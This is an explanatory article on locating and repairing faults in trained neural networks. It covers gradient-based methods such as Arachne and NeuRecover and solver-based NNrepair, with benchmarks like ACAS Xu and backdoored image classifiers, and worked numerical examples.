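# Locating and repairing faults in neural networks, and why heuristic repair does not guarantee the result

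## What it means to repair a neural network

Neural network repair means changing a trained neural network so that it meets a requirement it currently breaks, while preserving the rest of its behaviour. Typically, the network is already in use and its operator wants to correct a fault without building a new network. For example, an image classifier may mistake stop signs for yield signs, or a collision-avoidance system may advise a needless turn. Many methods start with fault localisation, which ranks neurons or weights by how responsible they seem for the wrong outputs, and then adjust only the highest-ranked ones. Other methods use a mathematical solver to choose new weights. Researchers disagree about how much either kind of repair establishes, most sharply when the requirement covers infinitely many inputs.

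### Layers, weights and gradients

A layered network is a function f that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another, such as a score for each possible label. The calculation runs through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function, the activation function, to the sum. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, write the step for layer i as

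vᵢ = σᵢ(Wᵢ vᵢ₋₁)

where v₀ is the input, Wᵢ is the layer's table of weights and σᵢ is its activation function. An image classifier normally picks the label with the highest score in the last layer.

Training sets a network's weights. A loss function measures, as a single number, how far the network's output is from the desired one. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. Nobody picks the individual values. Even SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier that Sotoudeh and Thakur use as an example, has 727,626 parameters.

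### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

The most common activation function in the repair literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), where z is the neuron's weighted sum. The neuron is on and outputs z when z is positive, and it is off and outputs zero when z is negative. An input's activation pattern is the record of which neurons are on and which are off for that input.

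For inputs that share an activation pattern, each neuron either always outputs zero or always outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. Composing weighted sums gives another weighted sum, so the network computes a single linear (strictly, affine) function, Ax + b, on that set of inputs. Each such set is called a linear region, and together the linear regions cover the input space.

Sotoudeh and Thakur give the example of a network with one input x, between −1 and 2, and three hidden neurons. One neuron is on when x is negative, another when x is positive, and the third only when x exceeds 1. The linear regions are therefore [−1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, 2]. The output is −x on the middle region and stays at −1 on the last. Raising the weight between the input and the third neuron from 1 to 2 changes the output on the last region to x − 1 and extends that region from [1, 2] to [0.5, 2]. The weight thus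 controls both the function within the region and the position of the region's border. Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute much of the difficulty of repair to this double role, because a weight's effect on the output for a fixed input changes whenever that input ends up in a different region.

### Properties, points and regions

A property consists of an input set and an output set. A network f satisfies it if f(x) lies in the output set for every x in the input set. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a box as the input set, with a lower and an upper limit for each input variable, and defines the output set by linear inequalities between the network's output scores.

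The smallest input set contains a single input. For example, SqueezeNet labels one photograph of a fox squirrel as a sea lion, with 99% confidence. The property that rules out this error has an input set containing only that photograph and an output set containing all lists of scores in which "fox squirrel" scores highest.

The operator may also want the answer to hold under small changes to the picture. The input set is then a box centred on the photograph, containing every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most some amount δ. The output set stays the same. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early program for checking ReLU networks, calls a network with this property δ-locally-robust at that image. Pixel values are treated as real numbers, so even a tiny box contains infinitely many images.

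A property need not refer to any particular example. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 MB. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the *lowest* score wins. Property 2 of the ten that *Reluplex* lists applies when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away, the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less. It requires that "clear of conflict" never have the highest score, meaning that it is never the worst option. Ma and colleagues use the same name for a stricter rule, in which "clear of conflict" must have the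 lowest score. The difference matters when comparing results because a network can satisfy the original rule and still advise a turn.

Point-wise repair deals with a finite list of inputs, such as the squirrel photograph. Region-wise repair deals with infinitely many inputs, such as those in the box or those covered by the ACAS Xu rule. A task is region-wise if even one of its properties covers infinitely many inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur, for example, also repair all the images on the straight line between a clear picture and a foggy version of it. Running the network once on each listed input is enough to check a point-wise property, but the same check on a region would never finish. Certification work on the ACAS X family had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which *Reluplex* describes as insufficient to prove that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour.

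*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) defines the repair problem precisely: given a network, an input set A, an output set B and a budget k, decide whether changing at most k parameters can produce a network that sends every input in A into B. The problem is hard because it combines "there is a change" with "for every input". Even when the changed parameters can take only finitely many values, the paper places the problem in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains all of NP, and conjectures that it is among the hardest problems in that class.

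Much practical work uses a looser definition. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026), a repair succeeds if the measured violation rate falls to a chosen threshold or below and accuracy on clean data drops by no more than a set tolerance. Researchers can measure both on almost any network. But a threshold above zero allows some violations, and a measured rate of zero shows only that none occurred on the sampled inputs.

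### The recurring test cases

Repair research reuses a handful of test cases. ACAS Xu is the standard one for region-wise repair, partly because its networks are small enough for exact analysis. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, about 13,000 parameters. The same competition included an image classifier with 138 million. Even so, 300 on-off neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, although most of them never occur. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) checked ACAS Xu networks one linear region at a time. For two of the properties, searching a single region was enough to find the networks that violated them, while for Property 2 the search went through 10,000 regions to find most of the violating networks.

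Backdoored image classifiers are the usual case for point-wise repair. An attacker adds a trigger, such as a white square in the corner, to some training images and gives those images a label of the attacker's choice. The trained network behaves normally unless the trigger is present. In tests by Ma and colleagues, one such network classified 93.6% of ordinary images correctly but only 12.1% of images with the trigger. Their repair has to restore the correct label, which is stricter than just avoiding the attacker's label.

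Adversarial perturbations are changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that make a network misclassify it. Requiring that none exist around a given image gives the box property above. On handwritten digits, Ma and colleagues let a chosen number of pixels vary by up to 0.1.

Unfair predictions fit the definition less well. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes individual fairness, where similar people should receive similar results, from group fairness, where a model should treat demographic groups alike. Individual fairness compares the outputs for two inputs, so a property about single inputs can express it only if each input describes a pair of people and two copies of the network run side by side. Group fairness, as the study defines it, is a difference between average accuracies, so no single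 input can show that a model violates it.

### Why not retrain?

Sotoudeh and Thakur give several reasons not to correct a network in the obvious way, by retraining it with the failing inputs added to the data. Training SqueezeNet takes days or weeks on modern hardware. The original data may be confidential or lost, or privacy rules may have forced the company to delete them. The training data for ACAS Xu, for example, are not public. Retraining can also change the network in arbitrary ways and introduce new errors, which can do harm out of proportion to their number. In an example from You et al., doctors who have grown used to one diagnostic model misdiagnose patients when an updated model fails in unfamiliar ways.

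Fine-tuning, which continues gradient descent on a small set of failing inputs, takes much less computation than full retraining and does not need the original data. Its main risk is drawdown, the loss of behaviour that was correct before the repair. Its success also depends heavily on settings such as the step size, and a failed attempt does not show that no repair exists, so engineers may have to try many combinations.

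In *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) present Arachne, a method that searches for new values for a few selected weights. They point out that the loss in ordinary retraining usually measures overall accuracy, whereas a user may care far more about one label than another and accept lower accuracy on the less important label to improve the other.

For small networks, saving training time is a weaker reason to choose targeted repair than it seems. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), fine-tuning with the networks' own training schedule took about three seconds per run and repaired all 18 test networks every time. You and colleagues compared 16 methods under one experimental set-up and found that those that retrain or fine-tune the whole model corrected more errors than those that adjust selected neurons. No method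 corrected the most errors while also improving accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and compatibility with the old model. The better reasons for targeted repair are therefore a lack of data for retraining and the wish to control what changes. Researchers who build repair tools tend to claim no more than this. In *RepTran* (2026), Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues describe repair and full retraining as complementary, and Sohn and colleagues offer Arachne as a stopgap until proper retraining is possible.

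### What "fault" means in a trained network

In ordinary software, a fault is a mistake that someone wrote, and a programmer can point to the line. Sohn and colleagues ask whether a misbehaving network contains a fault at all, since its misbehaviour emerges from training and its developers expect some of it. They keep the word for convenience and leave the question open. Without written mistakes to collect, nobody can compile a catalogue of known causes to check a localisation method against, so Sohn and colleagues used faults they produced by stopping training early and errors that remained in fully trained networks. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that no classifier is right about everything, so a single misclassification does not necessarily indicate a bug. Backdoors are closest to faults in the ordinary sense because somebody planted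 them, but even there the attacker tampered with the data and training produced the weights.

A network that violates a property is not necessarily wrong. *Reluplex* found that 35 of the 36 ACAS Xu networks to which Property 2 applies violate it. The violations later turned out to be acceptable behaviour, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is far away. By contrast, the counterexample to Property 8, an input that breaks the property, exposed a real disagreement with the original lookup table, and the plan was to retrain. In repair research, then, a fault can only mean a neuron or weight that seems responsible for outputs that break a chosen property. Calling it a fault does not imply that anyone made an error there, or that it is the only such neuron or weight.

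Researchers also differ on when to call a network repaired. In heuristic repair, they adjust the suspicious neurons or weights by search or gradient descent and accept the result if it does well on tests. In repair by linear programming, they restrict the changes so that the outputs depend on them linearly, and a solver then finds new weights that provably satisfy the property. A third approach uses a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the input set. Researchers may change the weights by any method, but they accept the network only once the verifier has proved the property.

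## Gradient-based repair and the case for small, targeted edits

Heuristic repair suits an operator who has a trained network, a handful of inputs it gets wrong and one kind of error to remove. Its proponents value it mainly because it leaves the rest of the network alone. In *NeuRecover* (2022), Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues point out that engineers who have investigated a network's failures and judged them tolerable must repeat part of that work whenever an update introduces new failures, even if overall accuracy rises. Companies also consider some errors worse than others. For *Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, car-industry partners supplied specific risk levels for different misclassifications, and practitioners from more than ten companies told Tokui and colleagues that they had similar priorities, such as never mistaking another sign for "go ahead".

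Changing few weights is one way to keep a repair from breaking correct decisions. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, targeted edits to very small networks changed a median of 3 parameters, and 14 of 16 repairs broke no correct decision. Fine-tuning at a constant learning rate changed 378 to 431 parameters and broke a median of 32 correct decisions. But an edit to few weights can still change them drastically, and every edit that set a weight to 100,000 or more failed once the network ran in 16-bit arithmetic, a low-precision number format.

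Heuristic repair also needs little data. The first version of Arachne used one to five failing inputs and 200 passing ones. The search for new weights only runs the network and checks its outputs, so it does not rely on the linear regions of ReLU networks and also works with other activation functions. Network size is less of an obstacle than it is for exact analysis. Ishimoto and colleagues repaired a vision transformer, an image classifier with 12 blocks of 3,072 hidden neurons each, in about eight minutes on average. Proponents also want a patch to correct unseen failures of the same kind. The search does not optimise for these directly, so only experiments can show whether a patch corrects them.

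### How Arachne chooses weights

The 2019 version of Arachne considers only the weights that feed the output layer. Sohn and colleagues reasoned that a change nearer the input would spread through more of the network and disturb more of its behaviour.

For each of these weights, Arachne computes the gradient of the loss on the failing inputs. If the weight wᵢⱼ connects neuron i to output neuron j, whose activation is oⱼ, the gradient is

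∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂oⱼ) × (∂oⱼ/∂wᵢⱼ)

Arachne sorts the weights by this score and keeps the top N_g. Sohn and colleagues set N_g to 20 times the number of failing inputs, so five failing images leave 100 candidate weights.

The gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to a weight, which differs from how much the weight currently contributes to the answer. Arachne therefore computes a second score for each candidate, the forward impact oᵢwᵢⱼ, which is the activation from neuron i times the weight. This product is the amount the connection adds to the output neuron's sum. Arachne then keeps the Pareto front, the weights that no other candidate beats on both scores.

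Suppose, for example, that a network mistakes a cat for a dog and gives "dog" a probability of 0.6. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient for a weight into the "dog" output is that probability times the incoming activation. Three such weights might score as follows:

| Weight | Incoming activation | Value of weight | Gradient | Forward impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
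| B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

B beats C on both scores, so B dominates C and Arachne drops C. A and B both stay, because A has the larger gradient and B the larger forward impact. This method doesn't require choosing a trade-off between the two scores. In the 2019 experiments, the Pareto front usually contained about five weights.

### Searching for new values

Arachne next looks for better values for the chosen weights with particle swarm optimisation. The algorithm keeps 100 candidate solutions, called particles. Each particle is a list of values for the chosen weights, so with five weights it is a point in five-dimensional space. The starting points come from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the weights of the whole output layer. In each round, every particle moves according to two formulas:

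vₜ₊₁ = χ [vₜ + U(0, φ₁)(p_l − xₜ) + U(0, φ₂)(p_g − xₜ)]

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ₊₁

Here x is the particle's position and v is its velocity. p_l is the best position this particle has found so far, and p_g is the best any particle has found. Each U is a set of random numbers between zero and the given limit. A particle keeps some of its earlier motion while turning towards both of the best-known positions. The constant χ slows the swarm so that it settles. With Arachne's setting of 4.1 for both φ₁ and φ₂, χ is about 0.73. The search ends after 100 rounds, or earlier if ten rounds in a row bring no improvement.

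"Best" means the highest value of a fitness function:

fitness = (N_patched + 1) / (Loss(I_neg) + 1) + (N_intact + 1) / (Loss(I_pos) + 1)

I_neg is the set of failing inputs, and I_pos is the sample of passing ones. N_patched is the number of failing inputs that the candidate corrects, and N_intact is the number of passing inputs that it leaves correct. Ordinary gradient descent cannot use these counts because they change in jumps, but a particle swarm can. The two losses reflect progress or damage that has not yet changed any label.

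The balance between the two terms depends on the sample sizes. Suppose there are five failing inputs with an average loss of 0.5, and 200 passing inputs with an average loss of 0.10. Correcting all five failing inputs raises the first term by about 3.3 if their average loss stays the same. If the average loss on the passing inputs then rises to 0.12, the second term falls by almost as much, even though all 200 answers are still right. With these numbers the formula strongly favours cautious edits, but with hundreds of failing inputs a repair could do much more damage and still improve the score.

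### What the first experiments showed

Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne on images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). For most tests, they stopped training the networks early, at below 90% accuracy. Arachne corrected a single misclassified training image in 20% of 30 runs on Fashion-MNIST, 63% on GTSRB and 37% on CIFAR-10. Choosing weights by gradient alone lowered the rate to 33% on GTSRB and 23% on CIFAR-10, and choosing them at random corrected nothing.

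The best-known result concerns cats that the CIFAR-10 network labelled as dogs, its most frequent error. Each run of the search used five such images. On average, the patches reduced this error by 27.5% in the training data and 21.3% in the test data. Nearly all the corrected images were ones the search had never used, so the patches generalised.

The patches also introduced new errors. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average patch corrected 106 and broke 98. Ninety of the corrected images were cats and 51 of the broken ones were dogs, which suggests that the patch mostly shifted the border between the two labels. On the clothing images, the patches for the most frequent error broke more test images (89) than they corrected (67). Sohn and colleagues also say that a patch shifts the network's priorities without teaching it anything new. Retraining on the same inputs corrected 549 CIFAR-10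 test images and broke 452. This was a larger net gain, but the new errors were spread across many labels unrelated to the repair.

In these experiments, a run succeeded if it corrected at least one failing input and broke none of the 200 sampled passing inputs. By this lenient standard, 80% of the cat-and-dog runs succeeded, although the average patch broke almost a hundred other images.

Arachne did worse when the five failing images showed different kinds of error, correcting 18% of them on CIFAR-10, compared with 49% when all five were cats labelled as dogs. *Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks* reports the same weakness for localised repair in general. Successive patches can also gradually reduce accuracy. When Sohn and colleagues tried to repair 20 errors one after another in a fully trained CIFAR-10 network, 15 attempts worked, and accuracy on held-out images fell from 72.3%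 to 70.0%. One patch, for a deer labelled as a bird, lowered accuracy by 0.64 percentage points.

### What changed in the journal version

Sohn, Kang and Yoo rebuilt much of the method for the journal version, *Arachne* (2023). It can choose weights from any layer, which requires a new formula for forward impact:

(oᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₗ oₗwₗⱼ) × ∂O/∂oⱼ

The first factor is the weight's share of the total input to neuron j, and the second is how strongly the network's final output O responds to that neuron. Sohn and colleagues compute both scores on failing inputs and on an equal number of passing ones, then divide each failing-input score by one plus the corresponding passing-input score. This lowers the ranking of weights that matter equally to right and wrong answers.

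Differential evolution replaces the particle swarm. For each candidate solution, it picks three others at random, adds a multiple of the difference between two of them to the third, and mixes the result with the original candidate. The new solution replaces the original only if its fitness is at least as high. The fitness function is also new. An input scores 1 if the network classifies it correctly and 1/(loss + 1) if not, and the total is the sum over passing inputs plus α times the sum over failing inputs. Since every correct answer scores exactly 1, making the network more confident about images it already gets right does not raise the fitness.

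In the main comparison, the new version of Arachne corrected 61.3% of unseen errors of the targeted type, averaged over five image classifiers and three error types each. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 27.5%, because the new experiments used fully trained networks and gave Arachne every error of the chosen type in half of the test set, instead of five errors. They also set α to 10, which gives more weight to correcting errors than to preserving correct answers. The competing method, Apricot, which trains copies of the network on parts of the data and uses them to adjust the original's weights, corrected 10.2%. Sohn and colleagues had shortened Apricot's retraining from 20 passes through the data to five because the full procedure took too long, and Apricot changed nothing on two of the five networks. Each repair took Arachne between 2 and 23 minutes, and Apricot between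 one and a half and nearly ten hours.

Repair still reduced accuracy on neighbouring labels. On CIFAR-10 with α at 10, repairing the most frequent error raised accuracy on the true label by 40 percentage points and lowered it by 37 on the label that the network had wrongly chosen. With α at 1, the gain was 5.7 points and the loss was 3.8. In a gender classifier, the error rate on images of women fell from 13.2% to 11.5%, while the rate for men rose from 2.7% to 5.6%. Total errors increased because the collection has more than three times as many images of men. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on which errors matter most to the operator.

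For a random mixture of errors, the gains were again small. Arachne corrected 10.8% of the CIFAR-10 errors it was given, but caused the network to misclassify 3.1% of the images it had previously classified correctly. The paper's text gives the second figure as 0.3%, but only the 3.1% in its table fits the reported net loss of about 14 correct images. The traffic-sign results were erratic, partly because each error type had few examples. Of the ten most frequent types, Arachne repaired several almost completely, left one unchanged and made another slightly worse.

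The journal version gives evidence that the approach extends beyond image classifiers. Sohn and colleagues repaired a network that classifies tweets about airlines and too often labelled complaints as neutral. The patch also reduced these errors on unseen tweets. The human labellers had been more confident about the tweets that the patch corrected than about those it did not, so many of the remaining errors may be ambiguous cases.

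### Limiting drawdown: NeuRecover and I-REPAIR

Tokui and colleagues traced the drawdown of the 2019 version to its use of failing inputs alone when choosing weights. Their method, NeuRecover, takes extra information from the training history. It compares the finished network with a copy saved earlier, one pass through the data before the end in their experiments. Regressed inputs are those that the earlier copy classified correctly and the finished network gets wrong. Improved inputs are the reverse. NeuRecover then selects

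W_localised = (B_reg ∩ F_reg) ∩ W_diff \ (B_imp ∩ F_imp)

Each set on the right contains the N_g highest-ranked weights by one measure. B is the gradient of the loss and F is the forward impact, each measured on either regressed or improved inputs. W_diff contains the weights that changed most between the two copies. The formula selects weights that changed a lot and affect the regressed inputs, but excludes those that affect the improved inputs. The idea is that an error the network once avoided should be relatively easy to undo.

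NeuRecover also uses a particle swarm, but its fitness function replaces the two counts with proportions, so the balance no longer depends on how many inputs of each kind the engineer supplies. It selects the passing inputs with the largest prediction error because they lie closest to the border with another label and are the easiest to break.

Tokui and colleagues compared NeuRecover with retraining and with their own implementation of the 2019 Arachne, whose code was not available. On one CIFAR-10 network, NeuRecover corrected 4.6% of the cats labelled as dogs and caused errors on 0.5% of the images the network had classified correctly. Arachne corrected 33.2% and broke 3.7%, while retraining corrected 17.3% and broke 4.9%. Overall accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points with NeuRecover and by 1.2 with retraining, but fell by 1.0 with Arachne. Tokui and colleagues acknowledge that NeuRecover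 repairs few errors.

The new fitness function probably contributes more to NeuRecover's results than the training history does. When Tokui and colleagues put Arachne's fitness function back into NeuRecover, the share of broken images on the same network rose from 4.1% to 18.7% in a test covering all error types. When they instead stopped excluding the weights that affect improved inputs, it rose only to 6.1%. The fitness function made the bigger difference on seven of the nine networks. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes a later variant, NeuRecoverLite, that doesn't use the history. It looks for weights that affect failing inputs but not passing ones, so engineers do not need saved copies from training.

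I-REPAIR uses gradients both to choose influential weights and to fine-tune them, leaving the other weights unchanged. Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio (2022) present it in *Repairing misclassifications in neural networks using limited data*. It needs a finite set of misclassified inputs but no access to the training set. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) places it close to NeuRecover because both try to change the answers on failing inputs with little effect on inputs that the network already gets right. Henriksen and colleagues report that, in the best case, I-REPAIR's accuracy loss was 90% smaller than that of other repair methods.

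It is unclear how well fine-tuning works on weights that another method has selected. When Sohn and colleagues fine-tuned only the weights chosen by the newer Arachne, the networks' performance hardly changed. They suspect that the loss changes too irregularly for gradient descent to make progress, whereas differential evolution can jump past the irregular regions. I-REPAIR makes its own selection, so the two results are compatible, but they suggest that the choice of weights and the method of changing them have to suit each other.

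### What a gradient score can miss

A gradient estimates the effect of a very small change to the network's current weights, but a repair may need a large change. Arachne's search, for example, starts from values drawn at random from the layer's general distribution, which can be far from the values at which it measured the gradient.

Ranking weights by gradient can miss a good place for a repair, as the one-input network from the previous section shows. Its third neuron computes max(0, wx − 1), with w = 1, and adds the result to the output. At x = 0.75 the weighted sum is −0.25, so the neuron is off and the network outputs −0.75. A slightly larger w leaves the neuron off and the output unchanged, so the gradient for w is zero. Doubling w, however, turns the neuron on and changes the output to −0.25. If −0.25 were the correct output, doubling w would repair the network at this input, but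 a gradient ranking would put w last.

The weights leaving a switched-off neuron have the same problem. Their gradient and forward impact are both zero because each has the neuron's activation as a factor. Adding forward impact therefore does not help when a neuron is off for every failing input, and a repair that needs to activate such a neuron has to find it some other way.

Even where gradients are not zero, they can favour weights that are hard to repair safely. In the journal version's CIFAR-10 test, selecting weights by gradient alone corrected more errors than the full method (13.6% against 10.8%), but the net loss of correct images was 103 instead of 14. Sohn and colleagues suspect that some high-gradient weights have little forward impact, so the search must change them drastically to alter an answer, which disturbs other inputs. Comparing failing with passing inputs only partly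 protects against this, because when a network is confidently right about an input, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, even for a weight that the correct answer depends on. *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022) also found gradient-guided selection unstable, with good repairs on some tasks and useless ones on others.

The ranking depends on the failing inputs as well. In the 2019 experiments, each cat-and-dog run on CIFAR-10 selected about five weights, and the 30 runs together selected 86 different ones. Sohn and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that localisation works, since 30 runs with no overlap would have selected about 160. But the network was the same in every run and the 2019 ranking uses no passing inputs, so the differences must come from which five images each run received. If a property covers a region of inputs, failures in unsampled parts of that region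 therefore have no influence on which weights the method selects.

Performance on newer networks suggests that the two scores are not enough. Ishimoto and colleagues applied Arachne to 18 sets of errors in a vision transformer, and it corrected 17.1% of the errors on average and 44.4% at best. Their method corrected 74.7%. It keeps both scores but multiplies each by a measure of how differently the attached neuron behaves on inputs the network classifies correctly and incorrectly, and how strongly it fires on the incorrectly classified ones. They also tested a version of Arachne that let them set the number of selected weights. It still did worse than their method at every number they tried, so the gain did not come simply from changing more weights.

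## Activation-based repair

Comparing activations can reveal a neuron that is off for every failing input, which a gradient ranking cannot find. A neuron is suspicious if it is normally on when the network classifies a stop sign correctly but off for a stop sign that the network gets wrong. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) bases a repair method on this comparison. It also replaces the search for new weights with a constraint solver, a program that looks for numbers satisfying a list of conditions. The solver provides a limited guarantee that Arachne's search does not.

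### Learning patterns of correct behaviour

NNrepair changes the weights into one layer, which can be the output layer or a hidden layer. For a hidden layer, the engineer knows which label the network should output, but not what the layer's neurons should do. Tracing the right label back through all the later layers could produce more constraints than a solver can handle, so NNrepair learns a target for the hidden layer from the training data.

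NNrepair runs the network on many inputs, records which neurons in the layer are on, and trains a decision tree to predict the label from these records. Each branching point in the tree tests whether a particular neuron is on, and each path ends in a prediction. The test results along a path form a pattern that requires some neurons to be on and others to be off. Unlike the full activation patterns described earlier, these patterns constrain only some of the neurons in one layer. A pattern's support is the number of training inputs that match it. For each class, NNrepair keeps the pattern of correct classification with the highest support. In the experiments, average support per class ranged from 1,013 to 2,502 inputs, out of roughly 6,000.

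A pattern that fits the training data perfectly can fail on new inputs. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the current version of the pattern-learning tool and gives an example from a network that classifies handwritten digits. The pattern fixes the states of 15 neurons. All 917 training images that match it are correctly classified 2s, compared with 94.66% of the matching test images. The pattern also matches only about 18% of the correctly classified 2s in the test set, so most of those images produce other activations.

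Prophecy can pass a pattern to a verifier, which tries to prove that every matching input in a box around the supporting examples gets the expected label. If the proof fails, Prophecy shrinks the box and tries again, eventually using a single example. NNrepair omits this check and relies on patterns that are only empirically valid.

### From suspicious neurons to new weights

For each failing input, NNrepair takes the pattern of the correct class and flags the neurons whose on/off state differs from it. This left between one and ten neurons in the experiments. NNrepair then scores every connection into a flagged neuron:

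Score(Eᵢ) = mean of |Nᵢ(X) wᵢ| over failing inputs − mean of |Nᵢ(X) wᵢ| over passing inputs

Here wᵢ is the connection's weight and Nᵢ(X) is the activation of its source neuron on input X. A high score means the connection carries larger values on failing inputs than on passing ones. The score does not depend on whether the flagged neuron is active, so NNrepair can select weights that would activate it. For hidden layers, Usman and colleagues kept the connections with the top 10% of scores.

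NNrepair gives each selected weight an unknown change δ and runs the network on the chosen inputs while keeping track of the unknowns. Programmers call this concolic execution, because it mixes concrete numbers with symbols. The layers before the repaired one stay the same, so their activations are ordinary numbers. The weighted sum of a flagged neuron is then

Σᵢ (wᵢ + δᵢ) Nᵢ(X) + Σⱼ wⱼ Nⱼ(X) + b

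where i runs over the selected weights, j over the others, and b is the neuron's constant. This expression is linear in the δs. NNrepair requires it to be positive if the pattern has the neuron on, and zero or negative if the pattern has it off. It adds one such condition for each flagged neuron and each input, together with limits that keep the changes small, and passes the list to the solver Z3.

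Output-layer repair needs no learned pattern because the correct label is the target. NNrepair treats the output neuron for the class under repair as the suspicious neuron and selects five of its incoming weights. It then requires the correct class to score higher than every other class.

### A two-input example

Usman and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons:

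N₀ = ReLU(−x₀ + 2x₁)  N₁ = ReLU(0.5x₀ + x₁)

N₂ = ReLU(2N₀ − 1.5N₁)  N₃ = ReLU(−0.5N₀ + 3N₁)

y₀ = −1.5N₂ + 2N₃  y₁ = 2.5N₂ + 1.5N₃

The network chooses class 0 if y₀ is greater than y₁, and class 1 otherwise. It correctly assigns (1, 1) and (1, 0) to class 0, and (0, 1) and (−1, 1) to class 1. The input (1.5, 2) should also be in class 0. For this input, N₀ is 2.5 and N₁ is 2.75, which gives N₂ = 0.875 and N₃ = 7. Both outputs equal 12.6875, and the tie puts the input in class 1.

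On the two correct class 0 inputs, N₂ is off and N₃ is on. On the failing input both are on, so NNrepair flags N₂. The connection from N₀ carries 5 on the failing input and 3 on average over the four passing inputs, for a score of 2. The connection from N₁ carries 4.125 against an average of about 1.31, for a score of about 2.81, so NNrepair selects its weight of −1.5. To switch N₂ off, the change must satisfy

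2 × 2.5 + (−1.5 + δ) × 2.75 ≤ 0

which means that δ can be at most about −0.318. The solver returns −0.4 and the weight becomes −1.9. The weighted sum of N₂ on the failing input falls to −0.225, the neuron switches off, and the outputs become 14 and 10.5. The network now chooses class 0. The paper's table lists 13.3 for y₀ after the repair, which appears to be a misprint.

The following values, recalculated from the weights, also include a sixth input:

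| Input | Correct class | y₀ and y₁ before | y₀ and y₁ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 8 and 6 | 8 and 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 3 and 2.25 | 3 and 2.25 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.25 and 9.25 | 0.85 and 8.25 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | −7.875 and 13.125 | −7.575 and 12.625 |
| (1.5, 2) | 0 | 12.6875 and 12.6875 | 14 and 10.5 |
| (0.6, 1) | 1 | 5.125 and 6.925 | 5.905 and 5.625 |

In this small network, the class 0 pattern is a valid rule. If N₂ is off and N₃ is on, y₀ is 2N₃ and y₁ is 1.5N₃, so the network always predicts class 0. Proofs for larger networks are rarely this short.

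However, the constraints for class 0 do not ensure that class 1 inputs stay correctly classified. A change of −2.5 would satisfy all of them but move (0, 1) into the wrong class, because N₂ would switch off there too. Only the preference for small changes rules this out.

Even the small change introduces an error. Usman and colleagues use (0.6, 1), a slightly altered version of (0, 1), as an example of an adversarial input that the repaired network gets wrong, but the original network classified it correctly. The hidden-layer method cannot correct the error because N₂ and N₃ are both on, exactly as they are for (0, 1). Usman and colleagues therefore repair the output layer, raising the weight from N₃ to y₁ from 1.5 to 1.6. This raises y₁ to 5.945, just above y₀. The network now classifies all six inputs correctly, although this does not establish how it classifies the inputs between them.

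### What the solver guarantees

NNrepair repairs one class at a time because the constraints for all classes together would be very hard to solve. Each solution produces an "expert", a copy of the network with new weights for one class. An output-layer expert is guaranteed to correctly classify every input used to build it, both failing and passing. In the experiments, these inputs were five failing and five passing per class, plus up to 100 ordinary images for the poisoned and adversarial tasks. With larger sets, the solver often found no solution.

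A hidden-layer expert has a weaker guarantee. The inputs used to build it are guaranteed to match the pattern, but they get the right label only if the pattern implies that label.

Combining the experts can lose even this limited guarantee. Usman and colleagues tried four ways to combine them. Three of these run all the experts on an input and check which ones assign it to their own class. If exactly one does, its answer is used, and if none does, the original network's answer is used. When several do, "Naive" uses the original network's answer, "Confidence" uses the expert with the largest output for its own class, and "Voting" uses the class with the most support from the other experts. Suppose the solver has guaranteed that the expert for 3 recognises a particular image that the original network misclassified. If the expert for 7 also assigns that image to its own class, Naive returns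 the original network's wrong answer.

The fourth way, "Merged", puts all the changes into a single network. In a hidden layer, it averages the changes that different experts make to the same weight, and the average need not satisfy any expert's constraints. In the output layer, the experts change different neurons, so no averaging is necessary. But each expert's constraints are set with the other classes' scores held fixed, and merging changes those scores.

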